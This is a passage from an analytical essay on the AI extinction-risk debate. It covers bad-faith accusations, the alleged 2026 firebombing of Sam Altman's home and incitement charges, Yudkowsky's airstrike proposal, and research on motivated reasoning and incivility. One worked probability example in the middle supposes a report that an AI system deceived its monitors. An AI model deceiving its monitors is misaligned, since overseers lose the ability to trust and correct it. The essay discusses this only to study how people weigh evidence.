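| Sceptics have not read the arguments | An accurate summary of the arguments with objections | Anyone who understood them would agree |

The accusations in the right-hand column can be true. Companies do sometimes believe their own advertising, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without extinction warnings. Someone ingenious enough might find indirect evidence that it would have. But because nothing the accused do could count against these accusations, their conduct can't be evidence of guilt.

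Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a worried researcher at an AI company cares mainly about money, and that such a researcher would stay with probability 0.8 and a sincere one with probability 0.4. If she stays, his suspicion should rise to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67 per cent. If she resigns, it should fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 per cent. He should not treat her staying as proof of greed and her leaving as proof that she wants to be famous. If both choices would make him more suspicious, he should have been more suspicious before she chose, and he needs some other reason for that suspicion.

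Hubinger is a hard case for Elmore's rule. He works for Anthropic, and he told a huge audience that its product might kill everyone and that the company had no plan to prevent this. If that does not count as evidence that he is serious about safety, only his resignation could. Coxon did resign and gave up his Anthropic shares, and within days Tenbarge was treating his post as more industry hype. Even if he also sold his OpenAI shares, a critic who thinks he wants a career as a whistleblower would have no reason to change her mind.

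## Accusations of incitement: whether warnings of extinction lead to violence

People concerned about AI have faced accusations of incitement since at least 2023. The charge became much more serious on 10 April 2026, when a firebomb set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Showing that they mean what they say can help people answer a charge of bad faith, but not one of incitement, because a sincere warning may still move somebody to violence.

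### The attack and the case

The attack injured no one. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama threw the device at about 3:37 a.m., then went to the headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

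Officers recovered a document that, according to Villalobos, the suspect apparently wrote. It said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, listed the names and addresses of people who run or fund AI companies, and said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example". Another part discussed "our impending extinction".

These are allegations, and an affidavit of this kind has to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than conviction requires. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that state prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. He also faces federal charges over the device.

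He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026) and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI (Newsday, 2026). At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyers said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (Rodríguez, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The defence therefore seems to dispute his intent and state of mind more than his presence. As of that hearing, no court had decided what he did or why.

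Within 48 hours of the firebomb, police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them during the investigation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

### His contact with PauseAI

Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said he had held no role, attended no events and taken part in no campaigns. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes a message from December: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator told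 him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack without qualification. PauseAI also disclosed that a moderator had started deleting the suspect's messages after the attack, as the group normally does when it bans someone, before colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

The statement also argues that without organised, peaceful movements there would be more desperate people acting alone. This causal claim is plausible, but it has as little evidence behind it as the accusation it answers. If the prosecutors are right, two years in a moderated forum and a warning did not restrain this man, though they may have restrained others. PauseAI also called him a "lone individual", but *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify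 a woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, because they suspected she might have helped him.

### The charge

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), people on X replied that AI executives had often predicted disaster themselves.

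Incitement has a narrow meaning in American law. Since the Supreme Court decided *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the state may punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A forecast that AI may kill everyone falls far short of that standard. Krishnan presumably meant something weaker, that such forecasts make violence more likely whether or not the forecaster wants it. One can accept this weaker claim without blaming anyone, but the word "incite" implies blame.

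Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, makes the weaker claim at length. She argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She mainly criticizes industry leaders, including Altman and Elon Musk, so she can't fairly be accused of using the attack to protect the companies. She also thinks those leaders must be open about the risks.

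Her examples are the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski, Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and the Zizians, a cult-like group with roots in the rationalist movement that she says was linked to six deaths. Each combines a vision of catastrophe with violence, but she chose cases in which violence occurred, so they can't show how often such visions lead to it. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be around 100 million adults, almost none of whom commit such violence. Kaczynski is also a poor example because he began mailing bombs in the 1970s, long before warnings about superintelligence reached a wide audience.

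Abrams first says the rhetoric "may be worsening" violence, but by the end she writes that the narrative around AI "has led to" it, and that Moreno-Gama's mindset led him to attack Altman. She cites no experiment, and no court has yet heard the evidence about Moreno-Gama's state of mind.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes

Much of the argument concerns one article, published in *Time* in March 2023 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has long warned about superintelligence. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war between nations less than a breach of the ban. He also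 wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

Opponents have often shortened this to a call for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), published three days after the attack on Altman's house, Yudkowsky says that both quotations are fabricated. "Nuking" is false, because he proposed conventional weapons. "Bombing" is harder to judge, because it accurately describes an airstrike but omits who would carry it out and when. Someone who hears the paraphrase may picture a private citizen attacking a data centre, whereas Yudkowsky was describing states enforcing a treaty after diplomacy had failed.

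Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes describe the article as milder than it is. Liron Shapira, for example, summarised it as a point about what to do when somebody violates a treaty. A fair paraphrase would be that Yudkowsky wanted an international ban that governments would enforce by airstrike if necessary, even against countries that never joined and at some risk of nuclear war. Readers may find this appalling, but it is not a call for private citizens to attack anyone.

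Steven Balik, an investor who writes about technology, debated the article with Shapira soon after the attack. He called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", a blend of "esoteric" and "terrorist". When Shapira asked whether the word was itself incendiary, Balik said he would use it if Yudkowsky was going to mention airstrikes. He also said Yudkowsky was "full of hot air more than anything", which is hard to reconcile with calling him a terrorist.

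Shapira's objection is a good one. If a forecast about a technology can push an unstable person to attack an executive, then telling a large audience that a named man is a terrorist could push another unstable person to attack that man. Balik's other complaint was more useful. He said AI companies talk too mystically and should explain in practical terms what they are building and whom it benefits. The two found some common ground, and Shapira tried to state Balik's view in terms Balik would accept.

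### Warnings, laws and private violence

One of Yudkowsky's two main replies to the charge of incitement is that a belief does not become false because somebody might use it to justify violence. This is correct, but few of his critics claim otherwise. Krishnan and Abrams were talking about the effects of speech, and could say the same things about a true warning. Yudkowsky also says that opponents of regulation "want" any danger of extinction to imply unacceptable consequences, which accuses them of bad faith.

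A better version of the reply is that people who sincerely believe in a danger can't be expected to keep quiet about it just because a stranger may misuse what they say. If a warning lowered the chance of human extinction by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it would save, on average, 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive. A sceptic thinks the same warning would save nobody, and so would see any violence it caused as pure loss. The believer and the sceptic would disagree about whether to issue the warning even if they agreed on how much violence it would cause.

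That multiplication also explains why the critics are uneasy, because a disturbed person might use it to justify an attack instead of a warning. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he added that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

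Yudkowsky also replies that private violence could not prevent extinction. He argues that a ban has to work everywhere, since a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in San Francisco. If one executive or researcher disappeared, others would take over the work, and if one company failed, its rivals would buy the chips. He distinguishes legal force from private violence, because people can avoid a law's penalties by learning what it requires and obeying, but they can't predict or avoid a stranger with a firebomb. That is why most people don't feel threatened by someone who calls for a law, even though police enforce laws by force.

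The distinction between law and private violence is sound, and many people who want no ban at all would accept it. The argument that violence would be futile is a weaker safeguard, because it depends on a forecast about the AI industry that an angry reader could reject. PauseAI's statement that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for" does not depend on any forecast. Yudkowsky adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often. In the best-known figures, from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. Those campaigns mostly aimed to bring down governments or end occupations, so the figures are only a rough guide to a campaign for a technology treaty.

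### Experiments on violent language

For his 2014 paper "Fueling the Fire", the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran experiments to test whether violent wording increases people's support for political violence. Participants saw one of two versions of the same political message, one with mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, and the other in neutral language.

On average the metaphors made little difference, but they increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, particularly young adults. This suggests that an average can hide an effect on the few people of most concern, some of whom will be among a speaker's listeners if there are millions of them. But results for subgroups rest on fewer people and are more likely to be flukes. Kalmoe, Joshua Gubler and David Wood reported in 2018 that violent metaphors also hardened the policy views of aggressive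 partisans. That fits the earlier pattern but does not replicate the finding about support for violence, which is a different outcome.

None of this tests the charge against people who warn about AI. "We must fight the AI companies" is a violent metaphor, whereas "There is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone" contains no metaphor and names no enemy, though it may frighten people far more. Kalmoe also measured survey answers, and very few people who express some support for violence ever commit any. A more relevant experiment would give people the same forecast of extinction in either calm or alarming language, give a third group something unrelated to read, and then ask everyone about specific violent acts. Even that could not show who would carry out an attack.

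### Why a few attacks cannot settle it

Suppose an onlooker thinks two views are equally likely. On the first, AI executives would be attacked an average of once a year whatever anyone said about extinction. On the second, talk of extinction doubles that rate to two. If attacks occur independently, the chance of exactly one in a year is about 37 per cent at the lower rate and 27 per cent at the higher. After a year with one attack, the onlooker should be about 42 per cent confident in the second view, down from 50 per cent. If there had been two attacks that year instead, his confidence should rise only to about 60 per cent.

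If he instead expects one attack every ten years without the talk and one a year with it, the same single attack should make him about 80 per cent confident that the talk makes attacks more frequent. His conclusion depends mostly on his guess about the background rate, which nobody knows.

Even if attacks clearly increased, warnings of extinction would be only one of several possible causes. Days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Gibson found a note reading "No data centers". The Bridging Divides Initiative, a group at Princeton that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Residents usually object to data centres because of noise and electricity bills. Robert Pape, who studies political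 violence at the University of Chicago, has found growing tolerance of violence against officials and companies in general.

KRDO reported that Moreno-Gama had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of an insurance company in 2024. If the reports are accurate, he had taken in both warnings about extinction and the story of a young man who became a folk hero after a killing. He may also have been psychotic. It is impossible to know whether the April 2026 attack would have happened without any one of these factors. A writer for Transformer noticed that people who follow AI closely were quick to condemn the attack, while many outsiders on Reddit and Instagram cheered. Social media comments are a poor sample, but they are a reason to doubt that people approve of such attacks mainly because they believe in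 extinction.

### What critics are asking for

Calls to "tone down the rhetoric" can contain three requests, which people can accept or refuse separately.

Asking people to state a lower probability than they believe is asking them to mislead. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent may be wrong, in which case critics should show him why. If he still believed it but said 1 per cent to avoid inciting violence, governments would lose information about what Anthropic's staff expect, and the public would have good reason to distrust the next reassuring figure.

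A change of tone is a much smaller sacrifice. Altman asked for one after the attack, writing that fear about AI "is justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". A researcher can estimate the risk at "10 per cent" without describing executives as murderers, and can mention what lawful action would reduce it. Kalmoe's experiments, as far as they apply at all, support avoiding combat language. The request applies equally to Krishnan and Balik, and to Holly Elmore when she calls researchers sellouts.

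Yudkowsky, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned violence within days of the attack, which people can do without changing how likely they think extinction is or how they talk about it. Critics who kept demanding a condemnation had already received one. Those who wanted the groups to stop predicting extinction should have said so, because a condemnation of violence would not have satisfied them.

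## Experiments on biased reasoning and on how people explain their opponents

People who accuse an opponent of bad faith often think money or vanity has distorted the opponent's judgement. Psychologists have tested how much people's wishes affect their reasoning, and what people do once they decide an opponent is biased. One famous finding, that the best reasoners are the most biased about politics, has held up poorly in later research.

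### How a wish can affect a conclusion

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the starting point for most later researchers, distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Either goal affects which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person applies to the question.

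Kunda thought that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and that they usually give up the conclusion if they can't. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and may also work out a theory about why someone with her personality tends to succeed. Each piece of her case may be true, but she has an "illusion of objectivity" because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered other things if she had wanted to believe something else.

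If Kunda is right, an AI executive who hopes his product is safe is more likely to respond to a worrying test by remembering earlier false alarms than by simply ignoring it. A critic who has predicted disaster for ten years will likewise respond to a reassuring test by remembering tests that missed something.

Kunda also reviewed experiments in which researchers made people more careful. Participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, this worked only if he told participants, before they saw the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements. In another experiment, though, people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant information.

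She had to address the objection, raised by critics in the 1970s, that prior beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. The student, for example, may expect to do well because she usually has. Forty years later, critics raised the same objection to much larger studies.

### Knowledge, numeracy and politics

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, wanted to know why Americans disagree about facts that scientists have studied closely. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of science and their numeracy. If people played down the risk out of ignorance, those who knew more should have been more worried. Instead, they were very slightly less worried. Risk ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with science knowledge and −0.09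 with numeracy.

Values made a much bigger difference. People who favoured equality and collective action gave an average rating of 7.4, compared with 3.15 among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. In the first group, people with more knowledge and numeracy were a little more worried (a correlation of 0.08). In the second they were a little less worried (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among their best-informed members. Both correlations are weak, with even the larger one accounting for less than 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and a survey can't show what caused the pattern.

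For that, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In this version of the table, the cream made things worse. Of the 298 people who used it, 223 improved (75 per cent), compared with 107 of the 128 who did not use it (84 per cent). At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column labels swapped, so that the cream worked. For the rest, the table described cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and whether crime there had fallen or risen. This table also had two versions, and the correct answer to each suited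 a different political side.

Most participants (59 per cent) got the task wrong. More numerate people did better on the skin cream version, as expected. On the handgun ban version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's own side. Kahan and colleagues estimated that less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data went against it. Among highly numerate people the gap was 45 points. The researchers concluded that numerate people worked out the ratios when they disliked the quick answer and otherwise accepted it.

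Kahan thinks this makes sense for the individual. If an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City worries about the climate, his colleagues may shun him, while his opinion has no measurable effect on the climate. He is therefore better off believing what they believe, and if he is clever he will find better reasons for it. This theory is tempting to anyone in a bitter dispute because it explains how an opponent can be intelligent, well informed and still wrong.

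### Replications and a rival explanation

The two gaps in the handgun experiment differed by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the data were compatible with a difference as small as four points.

Later attempts to find the effect mostly failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one successful independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and a co-author of the original study replied to early failures that the samples were too small and not typical of Americans. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, discussed whether one of these failures was a convincing replication.

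Stagnaro and colleagues designed a study to address these complaints. They tested 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that the panel was good enough. They kept the original numbers but applied them to five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, but by almost the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics.

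For gun control the pattern was reversed. An answer that suited participants' politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This reversal may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant and only about 470 people saw the gun version, compared with roughly 555 in the original. The evidence from all five topics together is much stronger.

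Other experiments suggest that the bias depends on the subject and on how hard the problem is. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 Americans similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found only small and insignificant differences between Democrats and Republicans. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, a conference poster, report that people's conclusions leaned towards their ideology, but much less when the researchers simplified the problem. Kunda's account would predict this, because a clear answer is harder to argue against. Evidence about extinction from AI is seldom clear, so people's wishes may influence their conclusions more on that subject.

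The old objection about prior beliefs applies to much of this work. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that people who want only the truth can still read the same evidence differently, because they disagree about which sources to trust. For example, two researchers could easily read a report that an AI system deceived its monitors in different ways. Beforehand, the first thinks it 80 per cent likely that such systems deceive people, and the second 20 per cent. Both assume that half of all such tests are sound and give the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are no better than tossing a coin.

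For the first researcher, the chance that a sound test would report deception is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After reading the report, he should think this test was sound with probability 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60 per cent. For the second, the probability is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34 per cent. Neither man's estimate depended on what he wished were true, and both moved towards the report's conclusion. The first is now about 90 per cent sure that such systems deceive people, and the second about 37 per cent. An observer would still see each man giving more credit to evidence that fits his opinion, and might call one or both of them biased.

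Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this explanation in three studies published in 2021. They used the usual kind of experiment but also asked people what they already believed about the facts. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but it affected better reasoners no more than others. Better reasoners did tend to rely more on their prior beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues also allowed for prior beliefs, which reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Researchers can't measure every prior belief, so some of the remaining effect may come from beliefs they didn't ask about.

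Later research has cast doubt on the "backfire effect" that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010. In their study, conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. If this happened generally, arguing with committed people would be pointless or harmful. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and reported in 2019 that none backfired. On the whole, people's factual beliefs moved towards the truth even when it was awkward for their side.

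People are somewhat more likely to accept a reading of the evidence that suits their side, and their measured prior beliefs explain only part of this bias. Skill with numbers helps people get the right answer and does not generally make the bias worse. Informed Americans were further apart on climate change than uninformed ones, but nobody has shown that more partisan reasoning is the cause. These findings give little support to the idea that evidence cannot persuade clever opponents.

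### How people explain disagreement

In 1996, the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward explained why people tend to attribute disagreement to their opponents' shortcomings, with an idea they called naive realism. Naive realists believe that they see the world as it is, and that any reasonable person with the same information would agree with them. If someone disagrees, they assume that the person lacks the information, is too lazy or foolish to draw the right conclusion from it, or is biased by interest or ideology.

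People in the dispute about AI regularly use all of these explanations. Critics of Steven Pinker said he had not read about instrumental convergence, people on each side call the other side foolish, and Kat Tenbarge and Holly Elmore look for financial motives. None of these explanations allows for a well-informed, honest person who weighs the same evidence differently.

Ross and Ward discussed an experiment by Elizabeth Newton that shows how obvious people's own views can seem to them. Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of famous songs on a table and estimate how often a listener would recognise them. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, estimated that listeners would recognise about half of the songs. The listeners recognised 3 out of 120. Someone who has thought about superintelligence for ten years may be in the tapper's position when explaining the danger in five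 minutes, and may too easily conclude that an unconvinced listener is slow.

People have trouble correcting for this because they notice other people's biases more readily than their own. Pronin reviewed evidence of this "bias blind spot" in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*. Besides the wish to think well of oneself, she gives two reasons for it. People look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, and they find nothing because bias mostly works unconsciously. They are also convinced that they see things as they really are, which is close to naive realism.

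The bias blind spot is hard to remove. In *I AM Being Fair*, a set of three studies on personal conflicts, participants thought that their own view was fair and that people who disagreed were biased. In one study, the researchers got participants to favour people they liked, but the participants still said that liking had not influenced them. In another, the researchers explained this bias to participants and asked them to correct for it, but the participants failed. So a writer who begins by admitting that everyone is biased, himself included, may be no fairer in what follows.

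*Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* reports two studies, one on abortion and one on politics in general, in which partisans exaggerated the differences between the two sides, especially on the values that mattered most to their own side. A person who cares deeply about human survival may therefore assume that sceptics care little about it, and a campaigner against biased algorithms may assume that people worried about extinction are indifferent to racism.

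Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges studied the motives that opponents attribute to each other. In five studies published in 2014, they questioned 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Members of each group said their own side was motivated more by love for its own people than by hatred of the other, and said the reverse about their opponents. Israelis who showed this bias more strongly were also more pessimistic about a settlement. The bias shrank when the researchers offered Americans money for describing the other party's motives accurately.

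The effect of money suggests that the participants could have given fairer answers without it but had no incentive to. On social media, unkind accounts of opponents' motives get much more attention than correct ones. The comparison with the AI debate is loose, though, because people on both sides usually accuse their opponents of greed or vanity and rarely of hatred, and the two sides are not at war.

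### How suspicion of bias turns into conflict

It would matter less what people think of their opponents if they kept it to themselves. Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, tested whether such suspicions change the way people act. Their results fit together into a loop:

1. Two people disagree. Each thinks the other is biased, and Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, an article on this research, says that the amount of disagreement matters here.
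2. A person who thinks his opponent is biased chooses more hostile ways of dealing with him. Presumably he sees little point in reasoning with someone who isn't open to reasons.
3. The opponent sees the hostile behaviour and takes it as a sign of bias. He also becomes less willing to make a cooperative gesture.
4. He responds with hostility of his own, which confirms what the first person suspected.

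The evidence for the second step is the most useful because it shows more than a correlation between suspicion and hostility. In some of their studies, Kennedy and Pronin led participants to see an adversary as biased, and those participants then responded with more conflict, so the suspicion itself must have made the difference. The third step explains why the loop can continue even though each person thinks he is only reacting. Kennedy and Pronin call this loop a "bias-perception conflict spiral".

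A fairly small change in how strongly people respond to hostility can decide whether a quarrel ends or gets steadily worse. As an invented example, if each person answers with 70 per cent of the hostility he receives, an insult rated at 10 points draws a reply of 7, followed by 4.9 and then 3.4. If each answers with 110 per cent, the replies grow instead, and the fifth is about 16.

The quarrel between Scott Alexander and Pinker did not escalate, perhaps because Pinker answered the first attack with an apology. Elmore's exchanges look more like the loop. A researcher she calls a sellout has little reason to explain his decision to her, and she may take his silence as a sign that he has no defence. Two cases can't prove the mechanism, particularly since Pinker and Alexander admired each other before they fell out.

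A person who believes, perhaps correctly, that his opponent is biased can still break the loop by answering the argument. Whether he should give a biased speaker's word less weight is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether the speaker offers testimony or an argument.

### Does this apply to AI risk?

Most of these experiments used topics on which Americans have been divided for decades. Kahan says such topics are rare. Americans are not split along party lines over antibiotics or radiation from mobile phones, and on questions like these, people who understand more science generally get closer to the truth. The dispute about extinction from AI began among researchers, philosophers and bloggers, without clear party lines.

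But Kahan's theory applies to any group that people depend on and that expects them to hold a certain belief, not only to parties. Some communities in the AI dispute fit this description quite well. A young researcher whose friends, flatmates and employer all fear superintelligence would suffer for deciding that the danger is imaginary, as would a lecturer who decided that it is real when all his colleagues regard talk of extinction as corporate hype. Kahan's argument is weaker for people with influence. A senior researcher's opinion on AI may affect what a company does, so he has more reason to get it right than the refinery worker has on climate change.

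Directional goals can also come from sources other than group membership. Kunda counted any wish about the outcome as a directional goal, which would include a wish that comes from owning shares in an AI company. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review the argument that such wishes matter only when they involve a person's self-image. In their example, a coffee drinker who reads that coffee is unhealthy might resist the claim because he enjoys coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who he is. They consider the question open. They also point out that the link between an identity and an opinion can differ between countries. Gun control divides Americans by party but is much less contentious in many other places. An issue that doesn't divide people by party today may therefore come to do so.

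Critch and Krueger (2020) anticipated this problem in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which lists damage to public discussion among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely. They feared that AI risk could "someday become politicized", as climate change had, and that people's views of the danger would then be closely tied to their political ideology. They also cited research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist.

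Critch and Krueger warned that people worried about AI, and not only sceptics, could discourage discussion of the subject by raising too many alarms that turned out to be unreasonable. They suggested paying attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable telling each other and the public what they think. This is sensible to measure because it would reveal pressure from either side.

In 2025, general worry about AI in the United States was about equally common among Republicans and Democrats. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been more worried in Pew's earlier surveys, so the gap had narrowed. Gallup found in the same year that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for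 AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

The parties differed more over whom to trust. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Republican was president at the time, and the answers might well have been reversed under a Democrat. Even so, a party division could start this way, among people who share a worry but disagree about who should deal with it.

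These questions are an imperfect guide to views on existential risk, because people may worry about AI's effect on their jobs, their children's homework or fake videos without ever thinking about extinction. Both surveys also came before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026. The first reactions to those warnings did not follow party lines, since Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican, and Bernie Sanders, a socialist, were both alarmed. But voters often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already trust, so the lack of a party division in 2025 may not last. A good way to check is to measure each year how well people's votes predict their p(doom).

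### "Motivated reasoning" as an insult

Anyone who has read this research can use it against an opponent. "You are engaged in motivated reasoning" sounds more scientific than "you only believe that because it suits you", but it makes the same accusation and is just as hard to answer. It is also one of the ways naive realists explain why others disagree with them. Kahan writes in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that the findings are humbling, unless motivated reasoning leads us to see the bias only in people who disagree with us.

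The experiments also can't show that any particular person is biased. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 45 solve a problem like Kahan's when the correct answer suits their politics and 36 solve it when the answer doesn't, which is about the size of the effect Stagnaro and colleagues found. If an unwelcome answer never helps anyone, 55 of the 64 people who get the unwelcome version wrong would have got the welcome version wrong too. The other nine, about one in seven, made the mistake because of their politics, but their answers don't show which nine they are. A reader who sees a sceptic misread a study of AI deception, or a worried researcher misread a reassuring one, would usually do better to point out the mistake than to guess at the reason for it.

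## Experiments on what incivility does to audiences and opponents

Experiments on incivility have mostly studied bystanders, who usually outnumber the target of a public insult. When Scott Alexander called Steven Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable, for example, most of the people who saw it were bystanders forming their own opinions. The experiment closest to the dispute about extinction from AI concerned nanotechnology (engineering materials at the scale of atoms), whose risks were also uncertain and unfamiliar to most of the public.

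### The "nasty effect"

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *The "Nasty Effect"*, showed 1,183 American adults a made-up blog post about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, followed by comments from readers who welcomed the technology and readers who worried about it. Half the participants saw civil comments, and the other half saw comments with the same content and length but with swearing and name-calling added. MPR News' *Are online comments 'bad for science'?* (2013) reprints two of the rude ones. One commenter calls anyone who can't see the benefits "an idiot", and another calls people stupid for ignoring the danger to fish. Commenters on both sides were rude, as they often are in arguments about AI.

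Participants then rated nanotechnology from 1 (the benefits far outweigh the risks) to 5 (the risks far outweigh the benefits). Anderson and colleagues had expected rude comments to make the technology seem riskier, but they found no "significant direct relationship" between rude comments and perceived risk.

They did find an interaction, meaning that rudeness affected different people differently. *Polarizing comments*, a blog post about the experiment, gives approximate ratings from the paper's graphs:

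| Participants | After civil comments | After rude comments |
|---|---|---|
| Low support for nanotechnology | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| High support for nanotechnology | 3.0 | 2.85 |
| Highly religious | 3.14 | 3.28 |

The gap between supporters and opponents more than doubled, from 0.25 points to 0.65, but the increase was only a tenth of the scale's range, and both groups stayed fairly close to the middle.

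Marie-Claire Shanahan, a researcher in science education, points out in the post *Please don't blindly follow PopSci's lead and get rid of comment spaces* (2013) that the effect was small. Everything the experimenters measured, including age, prior opinions and the tone of the comments, explained 17 per cent of the differences between people's ratings. The two interactions with tone explained about 1 per cent.

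Shanahan also noticed that two signs in the paper's table of results seemed to contradict its text. A sentence from the paper, which Millington quotes in *Group Polarization*, gives the interaction between support and incivility as +0.09. That would normally mean that supporters saw more risk after rude comments, but the same passage says they saw less. Both signs she queried would be right if the researchers had given the civil version a higher code than the uncivil one, so this may only be a matter of labelling.

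### How the finding grew in the retelling

Two members of the team, Dominique Brossard and Dietram Scheufele, described the experiment in the *New York Times* in March 2013. They wrote that people who read rude comments ended up with a "much more polarized" understanding of the risks, and that a personal attack in a comment was enough to make participants think the technology's downside was greater than they had previously thought. The experiment had not found this second effect among participants in general.

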